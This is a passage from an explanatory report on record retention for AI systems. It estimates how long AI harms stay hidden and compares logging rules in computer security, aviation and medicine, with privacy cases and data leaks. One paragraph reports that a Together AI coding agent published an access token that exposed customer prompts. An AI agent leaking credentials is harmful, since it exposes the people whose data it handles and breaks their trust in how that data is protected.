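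Charniga and colleagues recommend a method that handles both truncation and uncertain dates, but they report that it estimated delays poorly in simulated epidemics with very rapid growth and long delays. AI harms may well have both. They also advise against correcting for truncation and growth at the same time, because doing both overestimates the average delay.

Both biases shrink once an outbreak is over and nearly all the cases have been reported. The equivalent for AI would be to study systems that organisations retired many years ago. That could give a decent estimate for older scoring tools, but it would provide little information about agents.

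Regulations require insurers to hold money for claims "incurred but not reported", where the damage has happened but the customer has not yet told the insurer. Insurers therefore have to estimate how many of these claims there are. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (Verbelen, Antonio and colleagues, 2019) describes the chain ladder as probably the most widely used method for doing this.

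The chain ladder uses the pattern of past years to fill in recent ones. In this invented example, a regulator counts harms at the end of 2025, grouped by the year they began:

| Harm began in | Found by the end of that year | Found by the end of the next year | Found by the end of the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 18 | 24 |
| 2024 | 20 | 36 | Not yet known |
| 2025 | 30 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

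For harms that began in 2023 and 2024, the count grew from 30 to 54 in the second year, a factor of 1.8. The count for 2023 grew from 18 to 24 in the third year, a factor of 1.33. Applying these factors to the later counts gives 48 harms for 2024 and 72 for 2025. The regulator has found 90 harms so far and should expect 144 in total, so about 54 are still hidden.

The calculation relies on two assumptions that may not hold for AI harms. It assumes that the pattern of discovery is the same every year, although a scandal or a new monitoring tool can change it suddenly. It also assumes that the 24 harms from 2023 are the final number, because the basic method can't extend beyond the longest delay in the data. A table covering three years would predict no harms with a delay as long as OxRec's.

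Results can also change a lot with the assumed delay. In the scenarios in *A Unified Micro-Model for Loss Reserves, IBNR and Unearned Premium Risk* (2025), halving the time customers take to report a claim cuts the proportion of unreported claims by more than a quarter, but changing the time the insurer takes to settle makes almost no difference.

Verbelen and colleagues suggest a useful check in which an analyst pretends it is several years earlier, predicts the number of late reports from the data available then, and compares the prediction with what happened. Anyone who estimates the number of undiscovered AI harms could do the same with old copies of an incident database, if the dates in it were good enough.

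### What incident databases can say about delay

The two best-known public databases are large enough for such methods. In spring 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the time between incident and report across either database. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database, but studied who was responsible and who responded, not how long it took.

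The AI Incident Database records a date for each incident and a publication date for each attached news article or court filing. A programmer could calculate the gap between the two dates for every entry in an afternoon. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that an incident, its discovery and its publication may be months or years apart.

The result would be hard to interpret, though, because it would combine the discovery delay with the disclosure delay. A publication date shows when the public found out, not when the organisation did. Incidents that editors had dated by publication would show no gap. Other gaps would be too long, since the report editors use to create an entry may not be the earliest. They prefer an article that everyone can read to an earlier one behind a paywall. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for more articles when new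 ones added nothing or when they ran out of time.

The OECD's monitor is even less suitable. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its software collects news about an event for four days, and later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues point out that articles about one incident often appear months or years afterwards. The monitor may therefore split such an incident into several entries, without showing how long it took to surface.

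Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that its figures for past years keep changing. An analyst could also compare old and new versions to see how the count for a given year grows, and build a table like the insurer's. But volunteers supply the entries, so a late addition may mean only that someone had time to enter an old article. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes a drop in reports in 2022 to limited data collection, not to fewer incidents. A chain ladder would treat entries added later to fill that gap as harms that were slow to be discovered.

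### Which harms reach a database

Even if every date were exact, the database would cover only the harms that someone entered. Mengesha and colleagues list six conditions for a harm to be entered. Someone must be able to detect the harm and recognise AI's part in it, a record must exist and survive, and someone must report the harm. The report must then reach the database, and the harm must fit the database's definition.

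A harm has to meet all six conditions, so small disadvantages multiply. If a dramatic harm has a 90% chance of meeting each condition, it has about a 53% chance of meeting all six. A slow, diffuse harm with a 50% chance of meeting each has less than a 2% chance of meeting them all. These percentages are invented, but Mengesha and colleagues also judge slow and diffuse harms to be among the least likely to appear. Their example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone ever identifying the pattern.

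A harm reaches the databases only if a record of it survives, which is a particular problem for studies of retention. If organisations delete the evidence of slow harms, fewer of those harms reach the databases, and the remaining cases make short retention periods look adequate.

Atherton and McGregor tell database editors to file a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an "issue", not an incident. An unexplained gap in a lender's approval rates could therefore stay out of the incident count until someone traced it to specific decisions.

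Both databases also depend heavily on journalists. Richards and colleagues say that the media favour surprising or controversial stories, and that nearly all the reports in the AI Incident Database are in English. Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database. He also said the growing number of entries partly reflects greater media attention.

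Work by Mengesha and colleagues suggests how many cases are missing from incident records. They looked for cases in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, a few of which covered many people. Using figures from OpenAI and others, the researchers estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations. The estimate rests on several rough assumptions, such as that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, but the gap would still be very large even if the estimate were far off.

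The mix of reported incidents also changes. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of them, according to a language model's classification of the database's entries, published by MIT. Many of these incidents involve fakes that their targets can recognise on sight. As their share grows, the average delay in the database will probably fall, even if unfair scoring models still take just as long to discover.

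Official reports could eventually provide better dates. The European Commission's template for reporting serious incidents has fields for when an incident started, ended and was detected, which is enough to calculate a delay. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the template doesn't define these dates. One company might give the day of the first complaint as the date of detection, and another the day its engineers found the cause. For OpenAI's German wiki, those two days would be almost three weeks apart. Sidhu and colleagues suggest asking whether each date is known, estimated or unknown, which would at least let researchers exclude the estimates.

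Researchers may not see the reports, because the AI Act does not require authorities to publish them. Companies have their own complaint files and bug reports, and probably know more than anyone else about how long harms take to surface. But *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that a detailed written account of a harm would help an opposing lawyer, so companies have a reason not to compile one. McGregor advises governments to start by collecting reports of security incidents, which are less contentious. That would produce more data on break-ins by AI agents, but little on unfair loan or benefit decisions.

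### Why famous cases may look too slow

Most of the cases in the comparison table are famous, and famous cases tend to have long delays. A fault that an engineer fixes the same afternoon rarely makes the news, but one that lasts seven years has time to harm many more people, and the delay itself adds to the scandal.

Suppose organisations discover 900 harms within a month and another 100 after five years. If journalists cover 5% of the quick ones and half of the slow ones, the public hears about 45 quick cases and 50 slow ones. Slow harms are then 10% of all the harms but more than half of those reported. Anyone who chose a retention period based on news coverage would keep most records for much longer than necessary.

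Famous cases may therefore overstate the typical delay, while right truncation understates it. Nobody has measured either effect for AI harms, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A larger collection of news stories would have the same two biases.

A regulator could get a better sample by choosing systems at random, examining each one whether or not anyone had complained, and dating any faults from the version history. Long-lasting faults would still be overrepresented, since organisations would already have fixed many of the short-lived ones, but statisticians can correct for that much more easily when they know how the regulator chose the systems. The OxRec inspection showed that such an examination can uncover a fault nobody had reported.

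## How computer security, aviation and medicine matched records to delays

Nobody has reliable figures on how long harms from AI systems stay hidden. Computer security and medicine have measured comparable delays for years, and air accident investigators count the recordings they have lost. All three fields have changed their record-keeping rules, with mixed results.

### Dwell time in computer security

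*Dwell time*, a kind of discovery delay, is how long an intruder stays in a computer system before anyone notices. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes the median for the break-ins it investigates each year. In 2011 the median was 416 days. It had fallen to 146 by 2015, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives 11 days for 2024 and 14 for 2025.

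Better detection probably explains part of the fall. Organisations found the first sign of a break-in themselves in 52% of cases in 2025, up from 43% the year before. But ransomware also became much more common after 2011, and criminals who lock a company's files and demand money have to announce themselves. This shortens the median even if detection doesn't improve.

A company can now keep logs for a much shorter time than in 2011 and still have a record of how most break-ins began. A common standard is to keep 90 days of logs, well beyond the 14-day median time to detection. Faster detection can therefore partly replace longer storage, and the monitors Anthropic now runs on its agents may have the same effect.

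Logs kept for 90 days often don't cover the start of an intrusion by those who are best at hiding. The median dwell time was 122 days for espionage, and also for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false names. In at least half of those cases, a company with 90 days of logs would have deleted the record of the first day before it found the intruder. Some spies used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM and stayed for nearly 400 days. Mandiant (2026) attributes the latest rise in the overall median to long stays like these. True dwell times are probably longer still, because the data leave out intrusions that haven't been found yet (right truncation).

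Attackers installed BRICKSTORM on network equipment that has little storage and can't run ordinary security software. These devices may not have room to keep logs for long, so Kutscher recommends copying the logs to central storage and keeping them there well beyond 90 days.

### SolarWinds and the 30-month rule

The software company SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that many US government agencies used to manage their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company and hid malicious code in Orion's updates, which gave it a way into customers' networks. The security firm FireEye detected an intruder in its own systems in November 2020 and later alerted SolarWinds, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, published by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The government began its response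 on 13 December.

The table shows which events an organisation's logs could still have covered on that day.

| Event | Age on 13 December 2020 | 90 days of logs | 180 days | 12 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First known break-in at SolarWinds, January 2019 | About 23 months | No | No | No | Yes |
| Intruders test altered code in an Orion release, October 2019 | About 14 months | No | No | No | Yes |
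| Malicious code goes into Orion releases, 20 February 2020 | Almost 10 months | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intruders remove the code from SolarWinds' systems, June 2020 | About 6 months | No | Borderline | Yes | Yes |

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) attributes the first date, January 2019, to SolarWinds' chief executive. The company's earlier timeline began in September 2019. Investigators moved the start back by eight months, presumably because some older records had survived.

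Many agencies had no such records. The House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022) quotes the auditor's finding that some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none. Even 180 days of logs went back only to mid-June, nearly four months after the malicious code was first put into Orion. Six agencies could not properly establish what had happened on their networks. SC Media reports that half of the 24 agencies reviewed said gaps in their logs and network coverage had slowed their response.

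The auditor also warned that the intruders might still have hidden access. Without old logs, an agency can't trace everywhere the intruders went, so it can't be sure it has removed them.

In August 2021 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, issued memorandum M-21-31. It required agencies to keep logs readily searchable for 12 months, then for another 18 in cold storage, a cheaper archive that takes longer to search. Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14* compares this 30-month total with the newer rules. Thirty months would have covered every event in the table, but the memorandum applied to agencies, so it would not have made SolarWinds keep the logs of its own network.

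Agencies had until August 2023 to reach the advanced level of OMB's scale, but GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) found that only three of 23 had done so. Another three were at the basic level, and 17 were below it. The agencies said their difficulties included a lack of staff and technical problems with logging. The scale covered more than retention, so some of the 17 could still have kept some logs for years.

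OMB withdrew the rule on 22 May 2026. Its director, Vought (2026), wrote in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* that most agencies had not found it feasible or cost-effective to keep vast quantities of logs "without clear utility". Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

The new memorandum sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs searchable, but its deadlines require agencies to reach only three months. The deadlines also don't start until the government's cybersecurity agency publishes technical guidance, which was due by 20 August 2026. In May 2026 GAO still listed as open its recommendations to 19 agencies on following the logging rules.

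A year of logs would have covered the infected Orion releases from the start, but would have fallen just short for an intrusion that lasted nearly 400 days. Because so few agencies followed the 30-month rule, nobody can say how much the extra logs would have helped. Agencies might have been able to keep a smaller set of logs for 30 months.

Vought also lists questions that the logs must help answer, such as who performed an operation, what they changed or destroyed and how an attacker got in. The AI Act has a comparable list only for systems that identify people remotely.

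### Recordings lost after two hours

A cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversations, radio calls and other sounds in the cockpit. When its memory is full, it records over the oldest sound. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule from the US aviation regulator, traces the required recording time from 30 minutes in 1966 to two hours, and now to 25 hours.

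A two-hour cockpit voice recording is usually enough for a crash, because the crash cuts the recorder's power and preserves the audio. After a less serious event, the crew lands and the recorder may keep running. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet lined up to land on a taxiway in San Francisco and flew low over two aircraft before climbing away. By the time airline officials learned how serious the event was, the recorder had overwritten the audio.

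In October 2018 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, recommended recorders that keep 25 hours of cockpit sound. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) lists 22 investigations since then that were hampered because a recorder had erased the sound. Ten of them concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. In three of the ten, the NTSB was notified late.

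The list includes the accident of 5 January 2024 that gives the NTSB's report its title. An Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 was climbing away from Portland, Oregon, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out. The aircraft landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The airline's manual told crews to cut the recorder's power after an accident, but this crew did not. Maintenance staff cut it later, when the oldest surviving sound was from about 80 minutes after the panel came off.

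The captain and a flight attendant had been unable to talk over the aircraft's interphone. Without the recording, investigators could not tell whether noise was the only reason, or whether better equipment, procedures or training would have helped. Alaska Airlines has since made its ground staff share responsibility for saving recordings.

Investigators also lacked records of the cause. In September 2023, Boeing workers opened the panel to repair nearby rivets, then closed it without its four securing bolts. UPI (2024) reports that Boeing kept its security video for no more than 30 days, so it no longer had footage of that work. Boeing staff had also never made the written record that company rules required.

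The NTSB established that the bolts were missing from marks on the recovered panel and a photograph taken at the factory, but it could not find out who had opened the panel. Everyone on board knew about the accident at once, but its cause was more than three months old, as with the false e-mails to the invented purchasing agent. Boeing would have had to keep factory video for about four months to show it, and a 25-hour voice recorder would not have helped.

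### The move to 25 hours

The longer recorders are arriving in stages:

| Aircraft | 25 hours required from | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| New commercial aircraft over 27 tonnes | 1 January 2021 | International standard, with a similar EU rule |
| New US airliners | 16 May 2025 | Congress |
| Other new US aircraft of about 27 tonnes or more, with up to 29 seats | 2 February 2027 | FAA |
| Lighter new US aircraft that must carry a recorder | 2 February 2029 | FAA |
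| Existing US airliners | 16 May 2030 | Congress |

The last deadline for US airlines to replace their old recorders therefore falls more than 11 years after the NTSB's recommendation. This deadline applies to the aircraft in the door-plug accident.

The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder adds at most US$5,209 to the cost of a new aircraft. Buying one for an existing aircraft costs much more, about US$25,000, because the owner has to replace a recorder that still works. Replacing the recorders on all of the roughly 23,000 US aircraft that have them would cost about US$582 million, not including installation.

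The 25 hours count only time when the recorder has power. If an airliner is switched on for 12 hours a day, its recorder erases the recording of a flight after about two days. That is long enough if someone reports a near miss the next morning, but not if the report takes a week.

Thirty-seven commenters on the FAA's proposal raised concerns about pilots' privacy. Pilots and their unions feared that recordings would leak, and that employers or prosecutors would use them. A longer recording can also include earlier flights unrelated to the event. Some warned that pilots might speak less freely in the cockpit, which could be dangerous.

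The FAA replied that its rules already forbid it to use these recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences. It concluded that the benefit to investigations outweighed the privacy concerns about recordings it holds. But it has no power over what airlines do with recordings they own, so the fears about employers remain largely unanswered.

The NTSB could make its case with a list of lost recordings because it knew about the events without them. A regulator would struggle to compile a similar list for biased credit scores, because they often leave no other evidence once the records are gone.

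### Drug risks that appear after approval

The harms of a scoring model are more like the side effects of medicines than like air accidents. A patient who has a heart attack usually can't tell whether a drug caused it, so researchers have to compare many patients.

Trials before approval are often too small and short to find such effects. MDedge reports that most of the main trials behind US approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 5,000, a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 people has an 18% chance of including even one case. If the effect takes a year to develop, a six-month trial will miss it.

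In a 2017 study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Fricker reports that they found 123 safety events by February 2017, including three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and 59 FDA safety announcements. The researchers estimated that 30.8% of the drugs had a safety event within ten years of approval. The median time to the first event was 4.2 years.

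Other studies give quite different delays. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites earlier research in which half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026) examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, on preliminary evidence, between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 36 later had a safety action, and the median time to the first was 2.2 years.

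Regulators have not necessarily become faster. The cancer study also counted less serious warnings, and only six of its drugs received a new boxed warning. The FDA had less evidence about the cancer drugs when it approved them, so doctors had more to learn afterward. Right truncation also affects the cancer study more, because its newest drugs had been on sale for only a few years, whereas Downing's group followed its drugs for a median of 11.7 years.

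Researchers can often study a drug's risks years later without a special record-keeping rule. Doctors and hospitals keep patients' files for their own purposes, outside the drug company's control. A pill sold in 2015 is also normally the same as one sold in 2010, so researchers can examine new patients even if the first patients' files are gone. In contrast, a lender that uses an AI model holds most of the evidence about its own decisions, and may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates.

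### Medical devices

Software in medical devices changes more often than drugs do. In August 2025, a team including Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University published a study of 950 FDA-authorised, AI-enabled devices in *JAMA Health Forum*. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices, in a total of 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

This looks much shorter than the delays for drugs, but right truncation affects these figures too, because most of the devices had been on the market for only a few years. Recalls also depend on someone noticing a fault. Doctors may soon spot a program that measures every heart wrongly, but one that misses slightly more tumours in women than in men could remain in use for years.

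The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 doubled the time that manufacturers must keep technical documentation for most devices, from five years to at least ten. For implants, the minimum is 15 years. The period starts when the manufacturer puts the last device covered by the documentation on the market, so a company that sells an implant from 2020 to 2030 must keep the documentation until at least 2045. This protects later buyers better than a period that starts with the first sale, although some patients may still have the implant after 2045.

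The regulation also requires hospitals to give most patients with implants a card that identifies the exact device. If a manufacturer recalls a batch 12 years later, a patient who has kept her card can check whether she is affected, even if the hospital no longer has her file. By contrast, a loan refusal letter normally doesn't identify the version of the model that scored the applicant.

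## The argument for keeping records longer, and the objections

Few people would object to a loan letter that named the model version, because a version number reveals nothing about the applicant. Keeping applications, conversations and agents' transcripts for longer is more contentious. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Some harms surface after organisations have deleted the records.
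2. The missing records would have changed what someone could prove or repair.
3. No smaller or less sensitive record would have been enough.
4. The benefit exceeds the cost to privacy, security and money.

All four can be true of a benefits decision and false of a private chat, so each kind of record needs its own argument for being kept longer.

### Whether the missing records would have mattered

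Some harms surface only after the relevant records are gone, but most of the evidence for this involves records that AI systems did not produce. The Dutch benefits office destroyed appeal files, Boeing no longer had its factory video, and several US agencies had no network logs from the start of the SolarWinds intrusion. Documented cases in which an investigation failed because an AI system's own log had expired are much harder to find. This may be because such logs are fairly new, and because a harm that leaves no record may never be investigated.

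It is less clear how much the missing records would have changed. Recent records are usually enough to prove a fault that still exists, so older ones matter mainly for finding the first victims and establishing what happened to them. Other evidence may be enough for that, as it was for most of the Dutch parents.

Officials can also have good records and fail to use them, as when the Australian government continued with Robodebt against its own lawyers' advice. Another example is the British Post Office, which between 1999 and 2015 prosecuted more than 700 people who ran its branches, relying on an accounting system called Horizon that sometimes showed money missing when none was. Fujitsu, which built Horizon, held detailed logs of the branches' transactions. When the Court of Appeal overturned 39 of the convictions in April 2021, it criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate properly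 and to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults. Those defendants needed someone to obtain the logs and show them to the defence, and a longer retention period would not have made anyone do that.

The second premise is therefore strongest in situations like OxRec's, where nobody had received a warning and individual victims need evidence about their own cases.

### Ways of keeping less

Live monitoring can make some stored records unnecessary, but it misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Organisations still need stored records, but they can make them smaller or less revealing in several ways.

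The simplest option is to keep decision records and delete the full content. An OxRec decision record would need the 13 answers, the result, the software version and the officer's judgement. At 500 bytes each, records of all 308,000 uses over seven years would take up about 150 megabytes, roughly as much as a minute of high-quality phone video. The probation service could have used these records to recalculate everyone's risk. But whoever designs the record has to guess which facts will matter, such as the cause of the blank "employer" field at the invented bank. Chatbot conversations are also hard to shorten this way, because a summary leaves out the exact words, which may have caused the harm.

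An organisation can instead keep the content but separate it from people's identities. It replaces each name and customer number with a random code, called a pseudonym. Someone who does not analyse the records holds the list that matches codes to people. Analysts search the coded records for faults, and if they find one, the holder of the list looks up only the people affected.

The code should be random, not calculated from something like a national identity number. A nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, so a thief who knows the method can try them all on an ordinary computer within minutes.

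Pseudonyms protect people better in a table of incomes and scores than in ordinary writing. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified user 4417749, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches about her town and her relatives. A long chat about someone's job, illness and divorce could reveal more. The organisation can make the records safer by destroying the list that matches pseudonyms to names, but then it can't contact the people in the records if it finds they were harmed.

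Another option is to keep a random sample. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a statistician needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

records. If the error rate is about 5% and she wants to know it to within one percentage point, n is about 1,825. She needs almost the same number whether the system made 50,000 decisions or 50 million. A platform could also sample people instead of posts and keep the whole feed of one user in 1,000, which would let researchers study gradual effects.

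Samples are of little use to individuals. If a bank keeps 5% of its files, 19 out of 20 wrongly refused applicants will have no file. Samples also tend to miss rare events, such as the six break-ins among Anthropic's 141,006 test runs.

### Why rerunning a decision may not work

An organisation can avoid storing much of its system's output if it can reproduce that output. It keeps the inputs, the exact model version and the settings, and an investigator reruns the decision when she needs it. This works well for a formula like OxRec's, which always gives the same result for the same answers.

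Keeping an old model to run again works less well when another company hosts it, as with many language models. The customer has only a connection to the model, and has nothing to run once the provider withdraws the old version. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That preserves the models but doesn't give a customer or a court the right to use them.

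Even the same model may answer the same prompt differently. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Engineers can turn that off, but small differences remain because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other people's requests the computer is processing. If two words are almost equally likely, the tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then diverges. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times with the random choice turned off and got 80 different answers.

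Rerunning a model can still help show whether an output was typical of it. If the model rejects the same job application in 97 out of 100 new runs, the original rejection was probably typical, but if it does so in only three, the applicant was probably unlucky. Neither result proves what the model wrote about her the first time. To rerun an agent, the investigator would also need the web pages, e-mails and memory entries it read, which may have changed since. It is safer to keep the output as well as the inputs, although that gives up much of the saving from keeping only the inputs.

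### Leaving the records with the customer

A provider can also leave the content with its customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires business customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. OpenAI is trying to avoid such a requirement. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts that some serious misuse becomes visible only across several interactions, while the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers look at each interaction separately.

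OpenAI's proposed system, Private Safety Processing, checks related interactions together. The content stays on the customer's computers, or is stored on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with a key that only the customer controls. If the software detects a risk, OpenAI's staff learn its type and severity but can't read the conversation. The company was testing the system with a few customers in August and planned to begin a wider release in September.

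This protects a hospital's or a bank's confidential data, but OpenAI can't check whether an alarm was correct unless the customer agrees to share the content. A customer who is misusing the model would therefore hold the evidence of that misuse. The announcement doesn't specify how long customers must keep the content.

A customer could also alter a record before showing it to anyone. Cryptographic fingerprints (hashes) guard against this. Software turns a record of any length into a short code, and changing a single letter of the record produces a completely different code. Finding a second record with the same code is practically impossible. The customer could keep the full log and send only the fingerprints to the provider or a regulator. In a later dispute, an expert would recalculate the log's fingerprint and compare it with the one sent at the time. If each new entry also includes the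 fingerprint of the one before, the expert can detect whether an entry has been removed from the middle.

A fingerprint proves only that a record has not changed since the fingerprint was taken, not that the record was true or complete. Nobody can recover a deleted record from its fingerprint. A record with few possible values, such as "approved" or "refused", also needs a secret random number added before the fingerprint is calculated, or anyone with the fingerprint could find the contents by trying each value.

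These methods weaken the third premise for scoring systems. Decision records, pseudonyms and a working copy of each old version would be enough to answer most of the questions that investigators asked about OxRec and Equifax. The premise is stronger for chatbots and agents because the full text is often the evidence, but the full text is also what people have most reason to want deleted.

### The privacy case

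People tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships, and about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to this. They may speak less freely if they expect a company to keep every word for years. European law limits how long organisations may keep personal data, and generally forbids them to use it for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for. For example, an employer that keeps its staff's chats to investigate faults in the chatbot shouldn't read them to find out who is looking for another job. But organisations are tempted to use the data they hold, and the only sure way to prevent such uses is not to keep it.

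The EU's Court of Justice has spent more than a decade on a similar dispute. A 2006 directive required telephone and internet companies to keep data on everyone's communications for six months to two years, for use against serious crime. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The court struck the directive down in April 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*. It held that such data could allow very precise conclusions about people's private lives. The directive covered everybody, including people with no connection to crime, and did not properly limit who could use the data.

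Some countries kept similar laws of their own. In *Tele2 Sverige*, in December 2016, the court ruled that they could not require general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime, though they could target particular people or places. In October 2020 it allowed general retention for a limited time if a country faced a serious threat to its national security. In September 2022 it rejected a German law that required general retention, even though companies had to keep location data for only four weeks and other communications data for only ten.

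In an April 2024 ruling on online piracy, the court was more permissive. It accepted general retention of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, if companies kept them strictly separate from other data so that nobody could use them to build a detailed picture of a person's life.

None of these rulings was about AI logs. A law that made chatbot companies keep everyone's conversations for years would closely resemble the laws the court rejected, and conversations reveal more than lists of telephone calls. A law that makes a benefits office keep the reasons for its decisions is much easier to defend, because it covers only the people the office has made decisions about, and they may need those records to challenge the decisions. The 2024 ruling also suggests that keeping records separate from people's identities could make longer retention easier to justify.

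### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

A duty to preserve evidence can affect people who have nothing to do with the dispute, as an order against OpenAI did in 2025. News organisations had accused OpenAI of using their articles without permission. They feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would destroy evidence by deleting their conversations. On 13 May, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output that it would otherwise have deleted.

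OpenAI objected that the order made it break its 30-day deletion promise to users around the world, but in June a more senior judge refused to overturn it. The two sides later agreed to end the order, and on 9 October Judge Wang released OpenAI from the duty to save new conversations, effective 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and keep saving conversations from certain accounts the news organisations had identified.

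The dispute then moved to which conversations the news organisations could read. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a random sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and another judge upheld that order in January 2026. The sample came from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. Opposing lawyers can therefore obtain conversations a company has stored for any reason, although the court used two of the methods for keeping less, sampling and removing identifying details.

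The order also gives investigators evidence that companies can suspend deletion quickly on a very large scale. A hold covering only accounts linked to the dispute would have been fairer to everyone else, but in May the news organisations did not know which accounts those were.

### Leaks of stored chats

Criminals can also steal the records a company keeps. In autumn 2026, attackers obtained customers' chats with the AI assistant of Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, held the chats. Fireworks had promised in its contract to keep none of Notion's data, but Notion found during its investigation that Fireworks had kept some (Cornelißen, 2026, *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*).

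The attackers reached Fireworks' computers on 24 October. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks first told Notion on 2 November that the attackers had taken some of Notion's data, which turned out to be artificial test material. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks by the next morning and deleted all its data there on 4 November. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the attackers might have taken customers' data too, and on 8 November it confirmed which customer data they had taken. Notion contacted the affected customers the next day.

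The leak affected less than 1% of Notion's workspaces, the areas that teams share. For the vast majority of those, the chats weren't labeled with their author or workspace. That limited the damage, although people may have typed names or passwords into the chats. Deleting data after a leak can also make the leak harder to investigate. Notion deleted its data at Fireworks before anyone knew that the theft included customers' chats, and it needed a copy of the stolen data from Fireworks to work out whom to warn.

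Samples can leak as well. Together AI, another company that runs models for others, had saved some customers' prompts from June and July 2026 for software testing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents then published a password-like token that gave access to them. Someone downloaded the samples and searched them for login details. Most came from only four days, so the store was far smaller than a full archive, but the prompts in it were still exposed.

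### The Dragos test of zero data retention

Together AI's samples included five fake login details that researchers at the security company Dragos had planted. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes the wider study. Moore's team sent two million prompts containing such decoys to AI services and found that three providers had been breached, prompts had been stolen and zero-retention settings had been ignored.

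The team sent the prompts between July and November 2026. Each contained fake secrets that appeared in no other prompt, such as a web link or a key to an empty Amazon cloud account. Any attempt to use a secret therefore showed that a person or a program had read that prompt, and the researchers could trace the attempt to the model, route and privacy setting involved.

Three AI providers did not know about break-ins to their systems until Dragos told them, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July. In the largest, the attacker took every test prompt sent during a few short periods in late October, including some that the provider had rejected before any model processed them. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. If so, a promise not to store the requests could not have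 protected them. In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen prompts had been sent with a zero-retention setting.

Dragos also found that companies ignored settings even when there had been no break-in. An unnamed Chinese AI laboratory's system opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. Opening a link does not prove that the laboratory stored the prompt, because software might open links while preparing an answer. But 24 days after one prompt, someone posted its secret link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so somebody must have kept a copy of the rest. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, adds that a large US provider opened a secret link more than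 two months after a single request to its search service.

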